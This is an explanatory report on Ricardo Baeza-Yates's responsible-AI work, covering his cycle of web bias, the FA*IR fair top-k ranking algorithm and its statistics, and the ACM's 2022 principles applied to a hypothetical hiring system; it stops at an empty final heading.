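# Ricardo Baeza-Yates on responsible AI: web bias, fair ranking and policy

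## Baeza-Yates, the institute and his 2018 account of bias on the web

Ricardo Baeza-Yates, born in 1961, is a Chilean computer scientist who spent most of his career on web search and now works largely on responsible AI. That is his preferred term for building and using AI so that it benefits people and the environment, and so that identifiable people and institutions are accountable for harm. Pompeu Fabra University, in *Ricardo Baeza-Yates, professor of Engineering at UPF, honoured* (2026), credits him with influential algorithms for finding patterns in text and with co-writing the most widely used textbook on search, with Berthier Ribeiro-Neto. He was vice president of research at Yahoo Labs from 2006 to 2016 and led teams of up to 150 people there.

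Northeastern University launched the Institute for Experiential AI in October 2019 with $50 million (Northeastern University, 2019). In Northeastern's *Northeastern names Usama Fayyad to lead Institute of Experiential Artificial Intelligence*, Fayyad, the institute's first executive director, described "experiential" AI as AI "with humans in the loop". Baeza-Yates used almost the same words in his 2021 slides, *Ethics in AI*. By 2023, he had changed them to "humans in control, not in the loop" in his slides for *Responsible AI*.

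He was the institute's director of research from January 2021 to March 2025, according to his *Brief Curriculum Vitae*. In May 2025 he became head of Barcelona Supercomputing Center's new AI institute. The center announced the appointment in *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute* (2025). He left by agreement on 31 August 2025 over "unfulfilled mutual expectations", according to the center's statement, which AIwire published as *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025). Since September 2025 he has been a part-time professor at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He is also chief scientist for search at You.com and a co-founder of Theodora AI, which sells software that detects and corrects biased language. Every page of his February 2026 slides, *Responsible AI & AI Governance*, still carries the name of the institute he left in March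 2025.

### The cycle

"Bias on the Web" came out in June 2018 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The institute did not exist yet; Baeza-Yates was chief technology officer of the search company NTENT and ran computer science programs at Northeastern's Silicon Valley campus.

He uses "bias" in a wide sense. Statistical bias is a systematic deviation caused by faulty estimation or sampling, as when a survey misses everyone without a phone. Cultural bias is a leaning that comes from shared beliefs. Cognitive bias affects how a person behaves and decides; web searchers, for instance, tend to choose answers that fit what they already believe. None of these has to involve discrimination, and some of the biases he describes are useful. For example, because most people want the same few pages, a network can store copies of them nearby and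 carry much less traffic.

His central claim is that the biases form a cycle. A small share of the people who write the web produce most of it, and people without internet access write none. The pages reflect their writers' leanings and gaps. An algorithm learns from a sample of those pages and may add a distortion of its own. A screen then shows a handful of results out of millions, and people click mostly on what they see first. Their clicks go back into the algorithm as evidence of quality. Some of those readers also write new pages based on what they found, which shifts the web that the next algorithm learns from slightly toward whatever the last one ranked highly. Baeza-Yates calls this feedback second-order bias.

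### Who writes the web

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper's *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2015), a study from Baeza-Yates's years at Yahoo. They ranked each site's active users by how much they had posted, then counted how many of the top users it took to account for half of all the content. A smaller group indicates a stronger activity bias.

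| Site | Period | People counted | Share who produced half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook wall posts, New Orleans network | 2006–2008 | about 38,000 active users | 7% |
| Amazon film reviews | 1997–2012 | about 889,000 reviewers | 4% |
| Twitter | March–May 2009 | about 12 million active users | 2% |
| English Wikipedia, first versions of articles | to 2014 | about 20.8 million registered editors | under 0.01% |

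The last row differs from the 2018 article, where Baeza-Yates gives 0.04% of registered editors, "approximately 2,000 people". Those numbers are inconsistent, because the original study found that 2,005 authors created half of the articles, and 2,005 out of 20.8 million is just under 0.01%. The 0.04% refers to the 10,000 busiest editors, who made a third of all edits. He also dates the Twitter data to 2011, but it is from 2009. These errors don't weaken his argument, since the correct Wikipedia figure shows that article creation was more concentrated than he reported.

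Comparing the rows with each other is riskier. Wikipedia's figure is a percentage of everyone who registered, while the others are percentages of only the people who posted something. If you divide Twitter's top group by all 42 million accounts instead, 2% becomes 0.7%. The percentage also depends on the length of the period. Half the tweets came from 5.8% of active Twitter users over a single week, but from 2.4% over three months. The top group was only about a quarter larger over the longer period, while occasional posters had tripled the number of active users. So Facebook's 7% over three years and Twitter's 2% over three months are weak evidence of which site was more unequal.

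The study does establish that a small and fairly stable group dominated each site. On Facebook, 72% of the users in the top group in the first year were still in it after three years. On Twitter, the top group received more than 35% of all follower links. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper see this as a problem for the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that many people's pooled judgment beats an expert's. They reason that the idea needs the judgments to be independent, and these users were closely connected.

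They knew that the number of reviews people write is a poor measure of their value. When they counted only Amazon reviews that at least one reader had marked as helpful, the share of reviewers who wrote half of them fell from 4% to 2.5%. One helpful vote is a low bar for quality, and it doesn't distinguish enthusiasts from people paid to write. Baeza-Yates came to suspect paid reviewers, and his 2018 article cites Amazon's lawsuits against nearly 1,000 people it accused of selling fake reviews. On Wikipedia, the result can also depend on how contribution is measured. *The elites and bourgeoisie* recounts a long dispute in which Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, reported that 2.5% of logged-in users made half the edits, while later researchers who measured contribution differently found that the many small contributors mattered more. Writing an article's first version is also different from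 writing the text that people read ten years later.

He calls the content at the other end, which nobody sees, the digital desert, and estimates its share at between 1.1% and 31%. The lower figure is the share of tweets by people with no followers, though some of those tweets may have had readers who found them through search. The upper figure comes from Wikipedia, where 31% of the roughly 1.35 million articles that editors added or changed in May 2014 had no visits in June. The visit logs include bots, so a page that only a crawler opened counts as read. A page with no visits in June may also have had some in July. Because the two figures describe different sites, they aren't lower and upper bounds on the same quantity. Baeza-Yates guesses that the true share for the whole web is in the lower half of the range.

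### What the pages carry

The next step in the cycle is data bias, meaning bias in the content itself. He cites estimates that more than half of the most popular websites were in English, while about 5% of the world's people spoke it as a first language. His example for gender is Wikipedia, where women were about 11% of the editors who stated their gender, just under 12% of those working on biographies and 4% of those working on geography. He reads the biography figure as a small bias in women's favor relative to the site as a whole. The evidence for that is weak, because the gap is less than one percentage point and includes only editors who chose to answer. These figures date from 2018 or earlier and shouldn't be taken to describe Wikipedia today.

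Baeza-Yates and his colleagues also counted links from websites in one country to websites in others and compared the counts with the first country's exports. For Spain, the correlation was above 0.8 after they excluded a few countries that had sold the use of their domain names. Across countries, it ranged from 0.6 for Brazil to 0.9 for the United Kingdom, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Links between countries therefore follow a pattern much like that of trade, and a search engine that treats links as votes will reproduce some of that pattern. These correlations don't establish that trade causes links. Large, rich countries have more websites to link to and also buy more goods, which could produce much of the pattern without any direct connection.

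Algorithms then learn from such material. The article describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers had a program learn word analogies from American news. The program produced the harmless pair queen and king, but it also treated nurse as the female counterpart of surgeon. The same researchers found a way to remove much of the gender component from the program's word representations, so Baeza-Yates treats inherited bias as something that can be reduced.

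### Clicks, exploration and tags

Clicks are easy to collect and give evidence of what people want, so search companies use them to tune their rankings. But this evidence is distorted by ranking bias, the extra clicks an item gets because it is listed high, regardless of its relevance.

Suppose a search engine shows two results 1,000 times each. Everyone sees result A, at the top, and it gets 300 clicks. Result B sits far down the page, where only 20% of people look, and it gets 60. (The numbers are invented.) On raw clicks A is five times as good. But a click needs two things to happen:

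$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{seen})$$

Once someone has seen the result, the chance of a click is 300/1,000, or 30%, for A and 60/200, also 30%, for B. The two are equally attractive, but a system that learned from raw clicks would keep B at the bottom only because it started there.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many people saw each result. If 40% of people had seen B, its appeal would be 15%, half of A's; if only 10% had, it would be 60%, twice A's. The formula also assumes that position affects only whether people see a result. If people trust the top result because it is at the top, some of A's 30% is still due to its position.

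No correction helps an item that the system has never shown, because there are no views or clicks to learn from. Baeza-Yates calls this presentation bias, and the usual answer to it is "explore and exploit": the system shows new items to a small part of its traffic, mixed in with the established ones, and promotes those that do well. Exploration can lose clicks. Say A gets 300 clicks per 1,000 showings, and a new result C takes its place in 50 of them. If C's true appeal is 10%, those 50 showings bring 5 clicks instead of 15, and the site loses 10 clicks in finding out that C is worse. If C's appeal is 50%, the site gains 10 clicks and can then get 500 per 1,000 by replacing A with C. Nobody knows in advance whether C will do better than A, and where clicks bring in advertising money, losing them reduces revenue.

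Tag recommendation has a different problem. A photo site asks people to tag their pictures and suggests tags that other users came up with. Accepting a suggestion is easier than thinking of a tag, so the better the feature works, the fewer new tags people supply, and the system ends up repeating its early ones. Baeza-Yates concludes that a site that relies on its users for tags should not recommend any. He reasons from how the feature works and does not measure how quickly new tags decline, so it is hard to say whether a milder fix, such as asking for one original tag first, would be enough.

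### Does the loop close?

Second-order bias is the boldest part of the article, and in 2018 it had the least evidence. Baeza-Yates gives the hypothetical example of a blogger who searches for a topic, quotes a few of the top results and publishes a new post, which search engines then index. He cites a 2008 study in which he, Álvaro Pereira and Nivio Ziviani found that about 35% of the content on the Chilean web was duplicated and could trace which pages derived from which. That shows a lot of copying in one country, but not how much of it happened because a search engine had ranked the source highly, since people also copy from pages they already know.

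Language models have since made a much larger test possible, because they learn from the web and then write a good deal of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web used to train AI models. They used software to detect AI writing and estimated its error rates from labeled texts and from crawls made before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI writing. After correcting for these errors, they found that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

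Other estimates of AI use are lower or show less growth. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. They also cite work by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. A level share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages as new pages are added, but it doesn't explain why the rise got faster. Graphite looked only at articles in English, while the larger study covers all kinds of pages in every language.

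So the output of these systems does return to the web in bulk. But the pattern doesn't seem to fit Baeza-Yates's cycle, in which highly ranked pages attract clicks and copies that reinforce their advantage. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages at the best-connected sites and 27.5% at the least connected, and the gap hardly changed when they allowed for differences in language, page length and type of site. The two least-connected tiers, mostly small businesses, local groups and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the growth. PageRank is not the same as a place in today's search results, but the low cost of AI writing still seems a likelier explanation for this growth than high ranking.

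*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of search engines that write an answer and cite web pages for it, classed about 16% of the cited pages it could retrieve as likely AI-generated. About 97% of those pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. The 16% share is lower than the 24% the larger study found on the web, so there is no sign that the engines favor AI text. The comparison is rough, because the larger study also counts pages that AI only edited and the two studies drew on different sets of pages. Still, a reader who asks such an engine a question will often get an answer that rests partly on machine-written sources.

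The last link is training, where Visokay and colleagues argue that older models shape the style and conventions of newer ones, which learn from a web the older ones helped write. This is plausible, and it resembles the tag problem, because a system that needs fresh human material makes it less necessary for people to supply any. But they measured how much AI text is in the archive, and neither their study nor the audit tested whether models trained on it become more biased. Developers also filter their training data. Baeza-Yates was right that the output would flow back, but the claim that each round makes the bias worse still needs evidence.

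Activity bias, in which a few people write most of the web's content, may have taken a new form. If a handful of models drafted much of the text on a vast number of small sites, the web could have fewer real authors even with more publishers than ever.

### Is awareness enough?

Baeza-Yates's first remedy is awareness, because designers can't correct a bias they don't know about. He ties the article to the ACM's 2017 statement on algorithms, which lists awareness first. He kept to this view in a later talk in Vienna, given while he was at the institute. According to his host, the Complexity Science Hub, he said the first step toward using AI responsibly is being aware of what you are doing.

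He never claims that awareness of bias is enough, and his own examples show that it helps more in some cases than in others. It mostly solves the problem with tags, because a photo site's designers can leave the feature out once they understand the problem. It helps much less with ranking. An engineer who knows that people overlook result B still has to find out whether 20% or 40% of them saw it before deciding whether to move B up. Detecting AI text is a similar case. Visokay and colleagues got low figures for the years before chatbots existed only after correcting for false alarms, so someone who knew about the problem but simply ran a detector over old web pages would have wrongly identified a fair amount of AI writing from those years.

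Baeza-Yates notes that websites often trade off user experience against advertising income. A company can know that its ranking buries good new items and still decide that exploration would lose too many clicks. It needs a target that someone has committed to in advance, because awareness alone gives it no reason to choose differently. FA\*IR, an algorithm for fairer rankings of people that Baeza-Yates co-authored, builds such a target into the ranking.

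## FA*IR, an algorithm for fairer rankings of people

A recruiter who searches a jobs site rarely reads to the end of the list of people it returns. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) aimed to pick the best k people from a much larger pool and rank them without placing a protected group unfairly low. A protected group is one that law or policy shields from discrimination, such as women or people with disabilities. Meike Zehlike, then at the Technical University of Berlin, is the first author of this paper and its 2022 sequel. Baeza-Yates is one of six authors on each, and was at Pompeu Fabra University for the first and the Institute for Experiential AI for the second.

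A fair share of the top 40 does little for women if the recruiter stops at ten. The algorithm therefore checks every prefix of the list, meaning the first place, the first two, and so on up to k. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) give a similar reason in their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, using the example of an admissions officer who interviews applicants in ranked order. The 2017 paper calls passing this check at every prefix "ranked group fairness".

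### The test

Someone first sets p, the minimum share of places that the protected group should have. Now imagine filling the list by tossing a weighted coin for each place, with probability p of choosing a protected candidate. Luck alone will often produce fewer protected candidates than p suggests, so the test rejects only shortfalls that the coin would rarely produce. If the first k places hold x protected candidates, the prefix passes when

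$$F(x; k, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i} > \alpha$$

F is the chance that the coin gives x protected candidates or fewer, and α is the accepted risk of rejecting a fair list.

With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a ranking can have no protected candidates in its first four places, because the probability of that is 0.6⁴, or 0.130, which is above α. For five places the probability is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, which is below α, so the first five need at least one protected candidate. One is still enough for the first eight places, where the probability of having at most one is 0.106, but not for the first nine, where it is 0.071, so the first nine need at least two.

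Zehlike and colleagues apply these minimums to three searches they ran in January 2017 on XING, a jobs site used mostly in German-speaking countries. The top ten copywriters included one woman, in seventh place, so the list fails at fifth place. The top ten economists also included one woman, in first place, and that list fails at ninth place. Among market research analysts, men were the minority, with two of the top ten places. That list passes at p = 0.4 but fails at p = 0.5, which requires three men.

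### Correcting α

Every extra prefix gives a fair list another chance to fail. With the minimums above, 7.8% of the lists the coin produces fail at the fifth place, and another 3.4% pass there but fail at the ninth. The test would therefore reject 11% of fair top tens, more than the 10% that α is meant to allow. The rate rises to 14% for a top twelve and keeps rising with length.

Each test therefore needs a stricter threshold for rejecting a list. Prefixes overlap almost completely, so a list that passes at place 50 will probably pass at 51. The usual correction ignores this overlap and treats the tests as independent. It would set the threshold for 100 places at about 0.001, which would let far too many unfair lists through. FA\*IR instead calculates the exact chance that a fair list fails somewhere, then searches for the threshold that brings this chance to 10%. For p = 0.4, the threshold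 is 0.0222 for 100 places and 0.0099 for 1,000. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo, 2020) describes an efficient version of this search.

The XING example leaves out the correction for simplicity, which obscures its effect. At the corrected threshold for 100 places, the first protected candidate is required by the eighth place instead of the fifth, and the second by the twelfth instead of the ninth. All three XING top tens would then pass at p = 0.4. In a list of 1,000, the first protected candidate is required only by the tenth place. The longer the list, the less the test requires of the first page, which is the page recruiters read. It is therefore better to set k in FA\*IR to the number of profiles people look at, not the number the database can return.

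### Re-ranking

A list that fails gets a new order. The algorithm needs each candidate's score, a label for group membership, k, p and the corrected threshold. It then works as follows:

1. Sort the protected candidates by score in one queue and everyone else in another.
2. Calculate the minimum number of protected candidates for each prefix.
3. Start at the top. If the next place would leave the list short of its minimum, give it to the best remaining protected candidate. Otherwise give it to the best remaining candidate from either queue.
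4. Repeat until the list has k people.

If the copywriters' order reflects their scores and the simple minimums for p = 0.4 apply, the woman in seventh place moves up to fifth, and the next-best woman, previously outside the top ten, enters at ninth. Three men drop one place each, and the man in tenth drops out.

FA\*IR always keeps people in the same group in order of score. A person loses out when someone with a lower score is ranked above them, and the loss is the gap between their score and the lowest score above them. For example, if someone scores 0.8 and the lowest score above them is 0.6, the loss is 0.2. The ordering loss is the largest such gap among people on the list, and the selection loss is the largest among people left off it. The authors use the largest loss instead of the average so that they can trace it to a particular person. They also prove that, among lists that meet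 the minimums and keep each group in order, FA\*IR's has the smallest possible selection loss and then the smallest ordering loss.

### What it cost in 2017

The authors tested FA\*IR on the XING profiles and three other datasets. The COMPAS data comes from a tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend, and the task was to list the 1,000 people least likely to do so. The German credit data covers 1,000 applicants, and the list includes 100 of them. The SAT data follows the real score distribution of 1.6 million American college applicants, and the list includes 1,500.

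One baseline ranks people by score alone. The other, by Feldman and colleagues, gives each protected candidate the score at the same percentile of the non-protected group. The table shows some of the results, with scores scaled from 0 to 1.

| List and protected group | p | Protected share, score alone | Protected share, FA\*IR | Ordering loss, FA\*IR / Feldman | Places lost by that person, FA\*IR / Feldman |
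|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.5 | 25% | 46% | 0.203 / 0.228 | 319 / 393 |
| German credit, under 25 | 0.2 | 9% | 15% | 0.044 / 0.166 | 7 / 8 |
| German credit, under 35 | 0.6 | 24% | 50% | 0.114 / 0.212 | 30 / 36 |
| SAT, women | 0.6 | 49% | 57% | 0.017 / 0.017 | 365 / 241 |
| XING economists, women | 0.3 | 28% | 28% | 0 / 0.611 | 0 / 5 |

Zehlike and colleagues call the changes in utility minor. That is right for NDCG, a standard measure of search quality that gives most weight to the top places. With FA\*IR, NDCG never fell below 0.985, where 1 is the ranking by score alone. It is harder to call the change minor for the person on the COMPAS list who dropped 319 places. The selection loss on that list was 0.109.

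The COMPAS row also shows that p isn't a strict minimum. The target was 50%, but the list ended at 46% because the test allows any shortfall that chance could explain. Feldman's method reached 51%, so some of FA\*IR's lower loss there comes from changing the ranking less. The under-25 row is a better comparison because both methods reached 15%. FA\*IR's ordering loss in that row was about a quarter of Feldman's.

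FA\*IR didn't change the XING lists, because the rankings the researchers gave it already passed its fairness test. They didn't have XING's own scores, so they ranked people by months of work and education multiplied by profile views. The experiment therefore can't show how FA\*IR would have altered the lists that recruiters saw.

### Several groups at once

The original algorithm handles one protected group. In *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) use an invented credit example to explain why running it once for each group doesn't work. Ranked by score alone, eight older white applicants come first, followed by an older black applicant in ninth place and a young white applicant in tenth. Young white and older black applicants each get p = 0.3, which requires one applicant from each group in the first seven places. Protecting only young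 white applicants moves the young white applicant up to seventh and pushes the older black applicant down to tenth. Protecting only older black applicants moves the older black applicant up to seventh and leaves the young white applicant in tenth.

Merging the two groups, with p = 0.6, has a different problem. If bias has lowered young people's scores more, older black applicants take third, fifth and seventh place, and the first young applicant ranks ninth.

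The extension replaces the coin with a die that has a face for each group. A prefix passes if the probability that no protected group comes up more often than it does in the prefix exceeds α. With two protected groups, p = 1/3 for each, four places and α = 0.1, a prefix with one person from the first group and nobody from the second has a probability of 5/81, or about 0.06, and fails. Two from the first and none from the second has a probability of 0.14 and passes, as does one from each, with 0.26. A surplus in one group can therefore make up for a shortage in another, within limits.

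A simple table of minimums no longer works because each place has several acceptable combinations, and each combination limits what can come next. FA\*IR instead stores the combinations in a tree with one level per place. When several branches are acceptable, it follows the most probable one, which in this example is one person from each group.

Computing the tree for 100 places and six protected groups takes several weeks, because the authors found no formula for the corrected threshold. Instead, they roll the die to make 10,000 fair lists, count how many the tree rejects, adjust the threshold, build a new tree and repeat. The finished tree also works for shorter lists with the same shares, and the authors point out that shares set by law seldom change.

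The results support treating protected groups separately. Ranking people in the COMPAS data by score put nobody under 25 in the top 500. Merging the under-25s with people aged 25 to 45 did not change this, because the older group took all the reserved places. The multi-group version brought the under-25s in, but it reduced NDCG by 3.5%, against 0.1% for the merged version, and moved one person over 45 down 287 places. The loss in NDCG depends heavily on the target. In another COMPAS experiment, three protected groups made up 17% of the people. Setting each group's p to its actual share reduced NDCG by 1.8%, while setting each to 25% reduced it by 18%.

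Separate groups also matter for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Piccirillo (2025), in *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings*, describe a top six with three women and three men, of whom two are Hispanic, two white and two Black. It looks balanced by gender and by race but has no Black women or Hispanic men. They find that most fair-ranking methods still consider one attribute at a time. The 2022 version of FA\*IR can give every combination its own p, but two sexes, two racial categories and three age bands already make twelve groups.

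### What the user has to supply

FA\*IR leaves the choice of p to law or to a voluntary commitment. Zehlike and colleagues cite the American goal that 12% of federal agency workers be people with disabilities, and Spain's rule that women make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. They claim only that FA\*IR can carry out a policy that someone has adopted, not that such shares are the only route to fairness. Leaving the choice to others is reasonable, but many job searches have no legal quota, and the analysts' list passed when p was 0.4 and failed when it was 0.5.

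The user must also already know that the original ranking rests on unreasonable grounds, because the algorithm can't determine this. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), offers a way to look for evidence by testing whether members of a protected group still rank lower than others after accounting for relevant qualifications. The test doesn't require access to the system's inner workings, but it would miss bias in the qualifications themselves. The 2017 paper gives the example of black pilots who have fewer flight hours because they get fewer chances to fly. A test that compares pilots with equal hours would not detect this disadvantage.

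Identifying who belongs to each group is a more practical obstacle. The authors reply that law or policy determines which groups are protected, but an employer still has to find out who belongs to them and may not be allowed to use that information.

The hardest problem is whether scores can be compared across groups. The 2017 paper measured losses by making that comparison, though it acknowledged that the scores could be biased. If a score underrates African Americans, part of the "loss" from moving them up isn't a real loss. By 2022 Zehlike and colleagues held that scores are comparable only within a group, so they don't search for the fair list with the highest scores and instead follow the most probable branch. But the algorithm still compares scores across groups whenever no minimum is due, because it then takes the highest-scoring person from any group.

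### Counting people or counting attention

The main alternative is to measure exposure, the attention a group gets from its positions. As Zehlike and colleagues recount, Singh and Joachims introduced this idea to fair ranking in 2018, and others extended it to attention that builds up over many rankings. The 2022 paper also uses exposure to evaluate its results, giving position i a weight of

$$v(i) = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

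First place counts for 1, third for 0.5 and seventh for 0.33.

Average exposure and FA\*IR's test can give opposite results for the same list. The woman ranked first among the XING economists has an exposure of 1, while the nine men below her average 0.39, so women do better than men by average exposure. Yet FA\*IR's simple test rejects the list at p = 0.4. Exposure seems the better measure if the recruiter will contact one person, and FA\*IR's test if the recruiter will interview all ten. Exposure also depends on an assumed rate at which attention falls down the list, which FA\*IR doesn't need and which is hard to estimate because of the ranking bias in clicks.

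Neither measure guarantees that anyone gets chosen. The 2022 paper cites a hiring study in which minimum representation led users to select more people from underrepresented groups but did not remove the users' bias. The paper suggests that women might need 60% of the places to get half the clicks in a field where users prefer men. It also says there is little evidence so far that re-ordering overcomes such preferences.

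### Later research and practice

*hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) keeps FA\*IR's procedure but changes its statistics. It objects that FA\*IR treats each pick as a coin toss with fixed odds, although each pick changes the pool of remaining applicants. With three protected people among ten applicants, the coin gives a 30% chance of picking a protected person at every place. But after a fair draw has picked one protected person and one other, two of the remaining eight are protected, so the chance is 25%. The difference starts to matter when the list takes more than about a tenth of the pool. The objection is therefore weak for searches of a large jobs site, the use FA\*IR was designed for, but strong for a university that admits most of its applicants.

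In one university cohort that Cartier van Dissel and colleagues studied, everyone in roughly the bottom 30% of the ranking was a man. The ranking failed their fairness test but passed the coin-based one. They still re-rank with FA\*IR's algorithm, using their own minimums. Ferrara also favors statistical tests over fixed cutoffs, because an apparent gap in a small intersectional group is often noise. His approach calculates how large a gap must be to be detectable in a group of that size.

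Companies appear to be further from such methods. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. The interviews are dated, having taken place in 2022, and are only indirect evidence about hiring because they covered recommendation in general. The engineers found academic methods hard to adapt and typically devised more than five new fairness measures per project, often starting from intuition. Their legal teams told them which sensitive attributes they couldn't use, and FA\*IR can't run without such labels. Two engineers said they had thousands of groups to consider, far too many for a method that needs weeks to prepare for six.

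Time was also short. One engineer said the team would normally just remove a feature if the fairness team asked, but that anything requiring a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Most told Yan and colleagues they could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's advice.

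## The ACM's 2022 principles and the institute's practice

The ACM's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, published in October 2022, sets out who should answer for the results of automated systems and what else their builders and operators owe the people affected. Baeza-Yates, then the institute's director of research, and Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, were the lead authors. Eight others made important contributions, and ACM (2022) credits the text jointly to its US and Europe Technology Policy Committees. The statement covers any automated system that makes or recommends decisions, whether or not it uses machine learning.

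### From seven principles to nine

The ACM's US Public Policy Council had issued an earlier list in January 2017. Its seven principles were awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. Baeza-Yates doesn't seem to have had any part in it. ACM's press release, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), credits the council's Algorithmic Accountability Working Group and doesn't name him. In a 2024 PyCon DE talk to software developers, *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*, he treated the list as other people's work and criticized it because its title mentions transparency, which isn't one of the seven principles.

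The 2022 list makes transparency a principle of its own and adds security and privacy. Awareness, which came first in 2017, is now one duty under "minimizing harm". The biggest additions are the first principle, "legitimacy and competency", and the last, "limiting environmental impacts". The first concerns whether anyone should build the system, while the 2017 list mostly concerned how to build and check it. In the talk, Baeza-Yates called legitimacy "my principle". The last extends harm beyond the people a system makes decisions about.

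Baeza-Yates's February 2026 slides compare the ACM lists with principles from the OECD (2019), UNESCO (2021) and the White House (2022). He finds counterparts to the environmental principle in the OECD and UNESCO lists but not in the White House list, which also lacks an accountability principle. Legitimacy is the hardest principle to match. He pairs it with UNESCO's "awareness and literacy" and the White House's "safe and effective systems", though neither name suggests a need for permission to build. UNESCO's proportionality principle seems closer, since the ACM statement covers proportionality under legitimacy, but he pairs it with minimizing harm.

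### A hiring system, from proposal to redress

The slides also assign the principles to stages in a system's life, from the first idea to the point where it harms someone. But in the statement, legitimacy comes first and the other eight apply at every stage as needed. Suppose, for example, that a supermarket chain gets 20,000 job applications a year and wants software to choose whom to interview.

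At the proposal stage, the principle of legitimacy and competency requires explicit authorization, expertise in both recruitment and computing, a scientific basis, and acceptance by the people the system will affect. Legal and ethical assessments must confirm that the risks are proportionate to the problem. If a vendor offers to judge applicants' conscientiousness from their faces, the project should stop at this stage, because a footnote in the statement rules out deploying projects with "no clear scientific basis" and gives inferring personality from facial images as its example.

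A good accuracy score wouldn't change this. In his talk, Baeza-Yates dismissed research that predicted people's politics from their faces with about 70% accuracy, because a system can reach that accuracy by relying on cues such as beards or earrings. The footnote doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, though, so a vendor with one favorable study could argue that its product has a scientific basis.

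During design, minimizing harm calls for an impact assessment, a study of whom the system could harm and how. Where possible, the system should also learn from actual performance, since past decisions may have been discriminatory. The chain should therefore train its software on how well employees did their jobs rather than on which applicants its managers picked. Those data would still be incomplete, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done.

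Security and privacy mean protecting the applicants' data throughout. For transparency, the developers should document how they chose the data and the model and how they looked for bias. The software should report a confidence level for each recommendation, so that a recruiter can take over when it is low. Developers should also make it easier for outsiders to test the software, for example by dropping contract terms that discourage publishing the results.

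Interpretability concerns the general procedure, while explainability concerns the individual decision. If the software marked someone down for a two-year gap in employment, a rejection letter that cites "strong competition" is a rationalization, not an explanation. The environmental principle calls for estimating carbon emissions from both training and use, and for keeping them reasonable given the accuracy the task needs. A small model that sorts applications nearly as well as a large one would usually be the better choice.

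Maintainability means keeping a log of changes, tests and errors once the system is running, and retraining the model when conditions change. For example, a model built for hiring cashiers may do badly when the chain starts hiring warehouse staff.

Suppose a rejected applicant of 58 suspects that age counted against them. Contestability and auditability require the chain to have recorded its data, models and decisions, so that an auditor can reproduce the result. Under the principle of accountability and responsibility, the chain is responsible for the whole system as it uses it and can't simply blame the vendor, even if nobody can explain the decision in detail. It should document how it will fix the problem and when it would suspend or abandon the software.

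The statement still gives the applicant no right to compensation and leaves liability to the law. Baeza-Yates and Matthews write only that regulators "should encourage" a means of challenging decisions. They also only encourage developers to document their choices and managers to provide explanations. But they want independent verification to be compulsory for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being.

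### Trade-offs

Applying every principle in full to every system would be expensive, so Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommend "impact tiers". The greater a system's impact, the more transparency and maintenance it needs. Their higher tiers include systems that risk human life and systems used in regulated areas such as hiring, housing and credit. They don't specify the number of tiers or the boundaries between them. This is slightly awkward for Baeza-Yates, who objects to the risk categories in the EU's AI Act because risk is continuous.

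The statement also warns that the best way to run a system is rarely the most accurate one, because some errors do more damage than others. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease. A test that is negative for everyone is 99% accurate but finds none of them. A test that finds 9 of the 10 but also flags 90 healthy people is only 90.9% accurate, yet it is far better if the follow-up is a cheap scan and a missed case is fatal. In medicine, a false negative can therefore be much worse than a false positive. In criminal justice the reverse can be true, because a false positive may put an innocent person in prison.

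Baeza-Yates illustrated both in his 2024 talk. A doctor told him that seeing ten healthy people was acceptable if it meant not missing one who was ill, the same ratio as in the example above. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In hiring, it is harder to say which error is worse. A false negative deprives an applicant of a job and a false positive leaves the employer with a bad hire, so an employer who sets the threshold alone will probably give too little weight to the applicant's loss.

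Trade secrets, privacy or the risk of people gaming a system can justify restricting access to qualified people, but they don't justify blocking outside scrutiny. A proportionate solution is preferable even if it costs more. The authors deny that explainability always reduces accuracy, and add that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. They leave the professionals applying the statement to strike the balance in each case, in consultation with the people affected.

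In June 2023, the ACM published principles for generative AI, which Baeza-Yates helped with but did not lead. They adapted the 2022 list and added four principles: limits and guidance on deployment and use, ownership, personal data control, and correctability. Ownership concerns intellectual property. Personal data control would let people keep their data out of training, and correctability would have providers keep public records of their systems' errors. The additions address problems that the hiring example barely raises, since a chatbot has no single intended use and may have learned from the work of millions of people who never dealt with its maker.

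### The institute's practice

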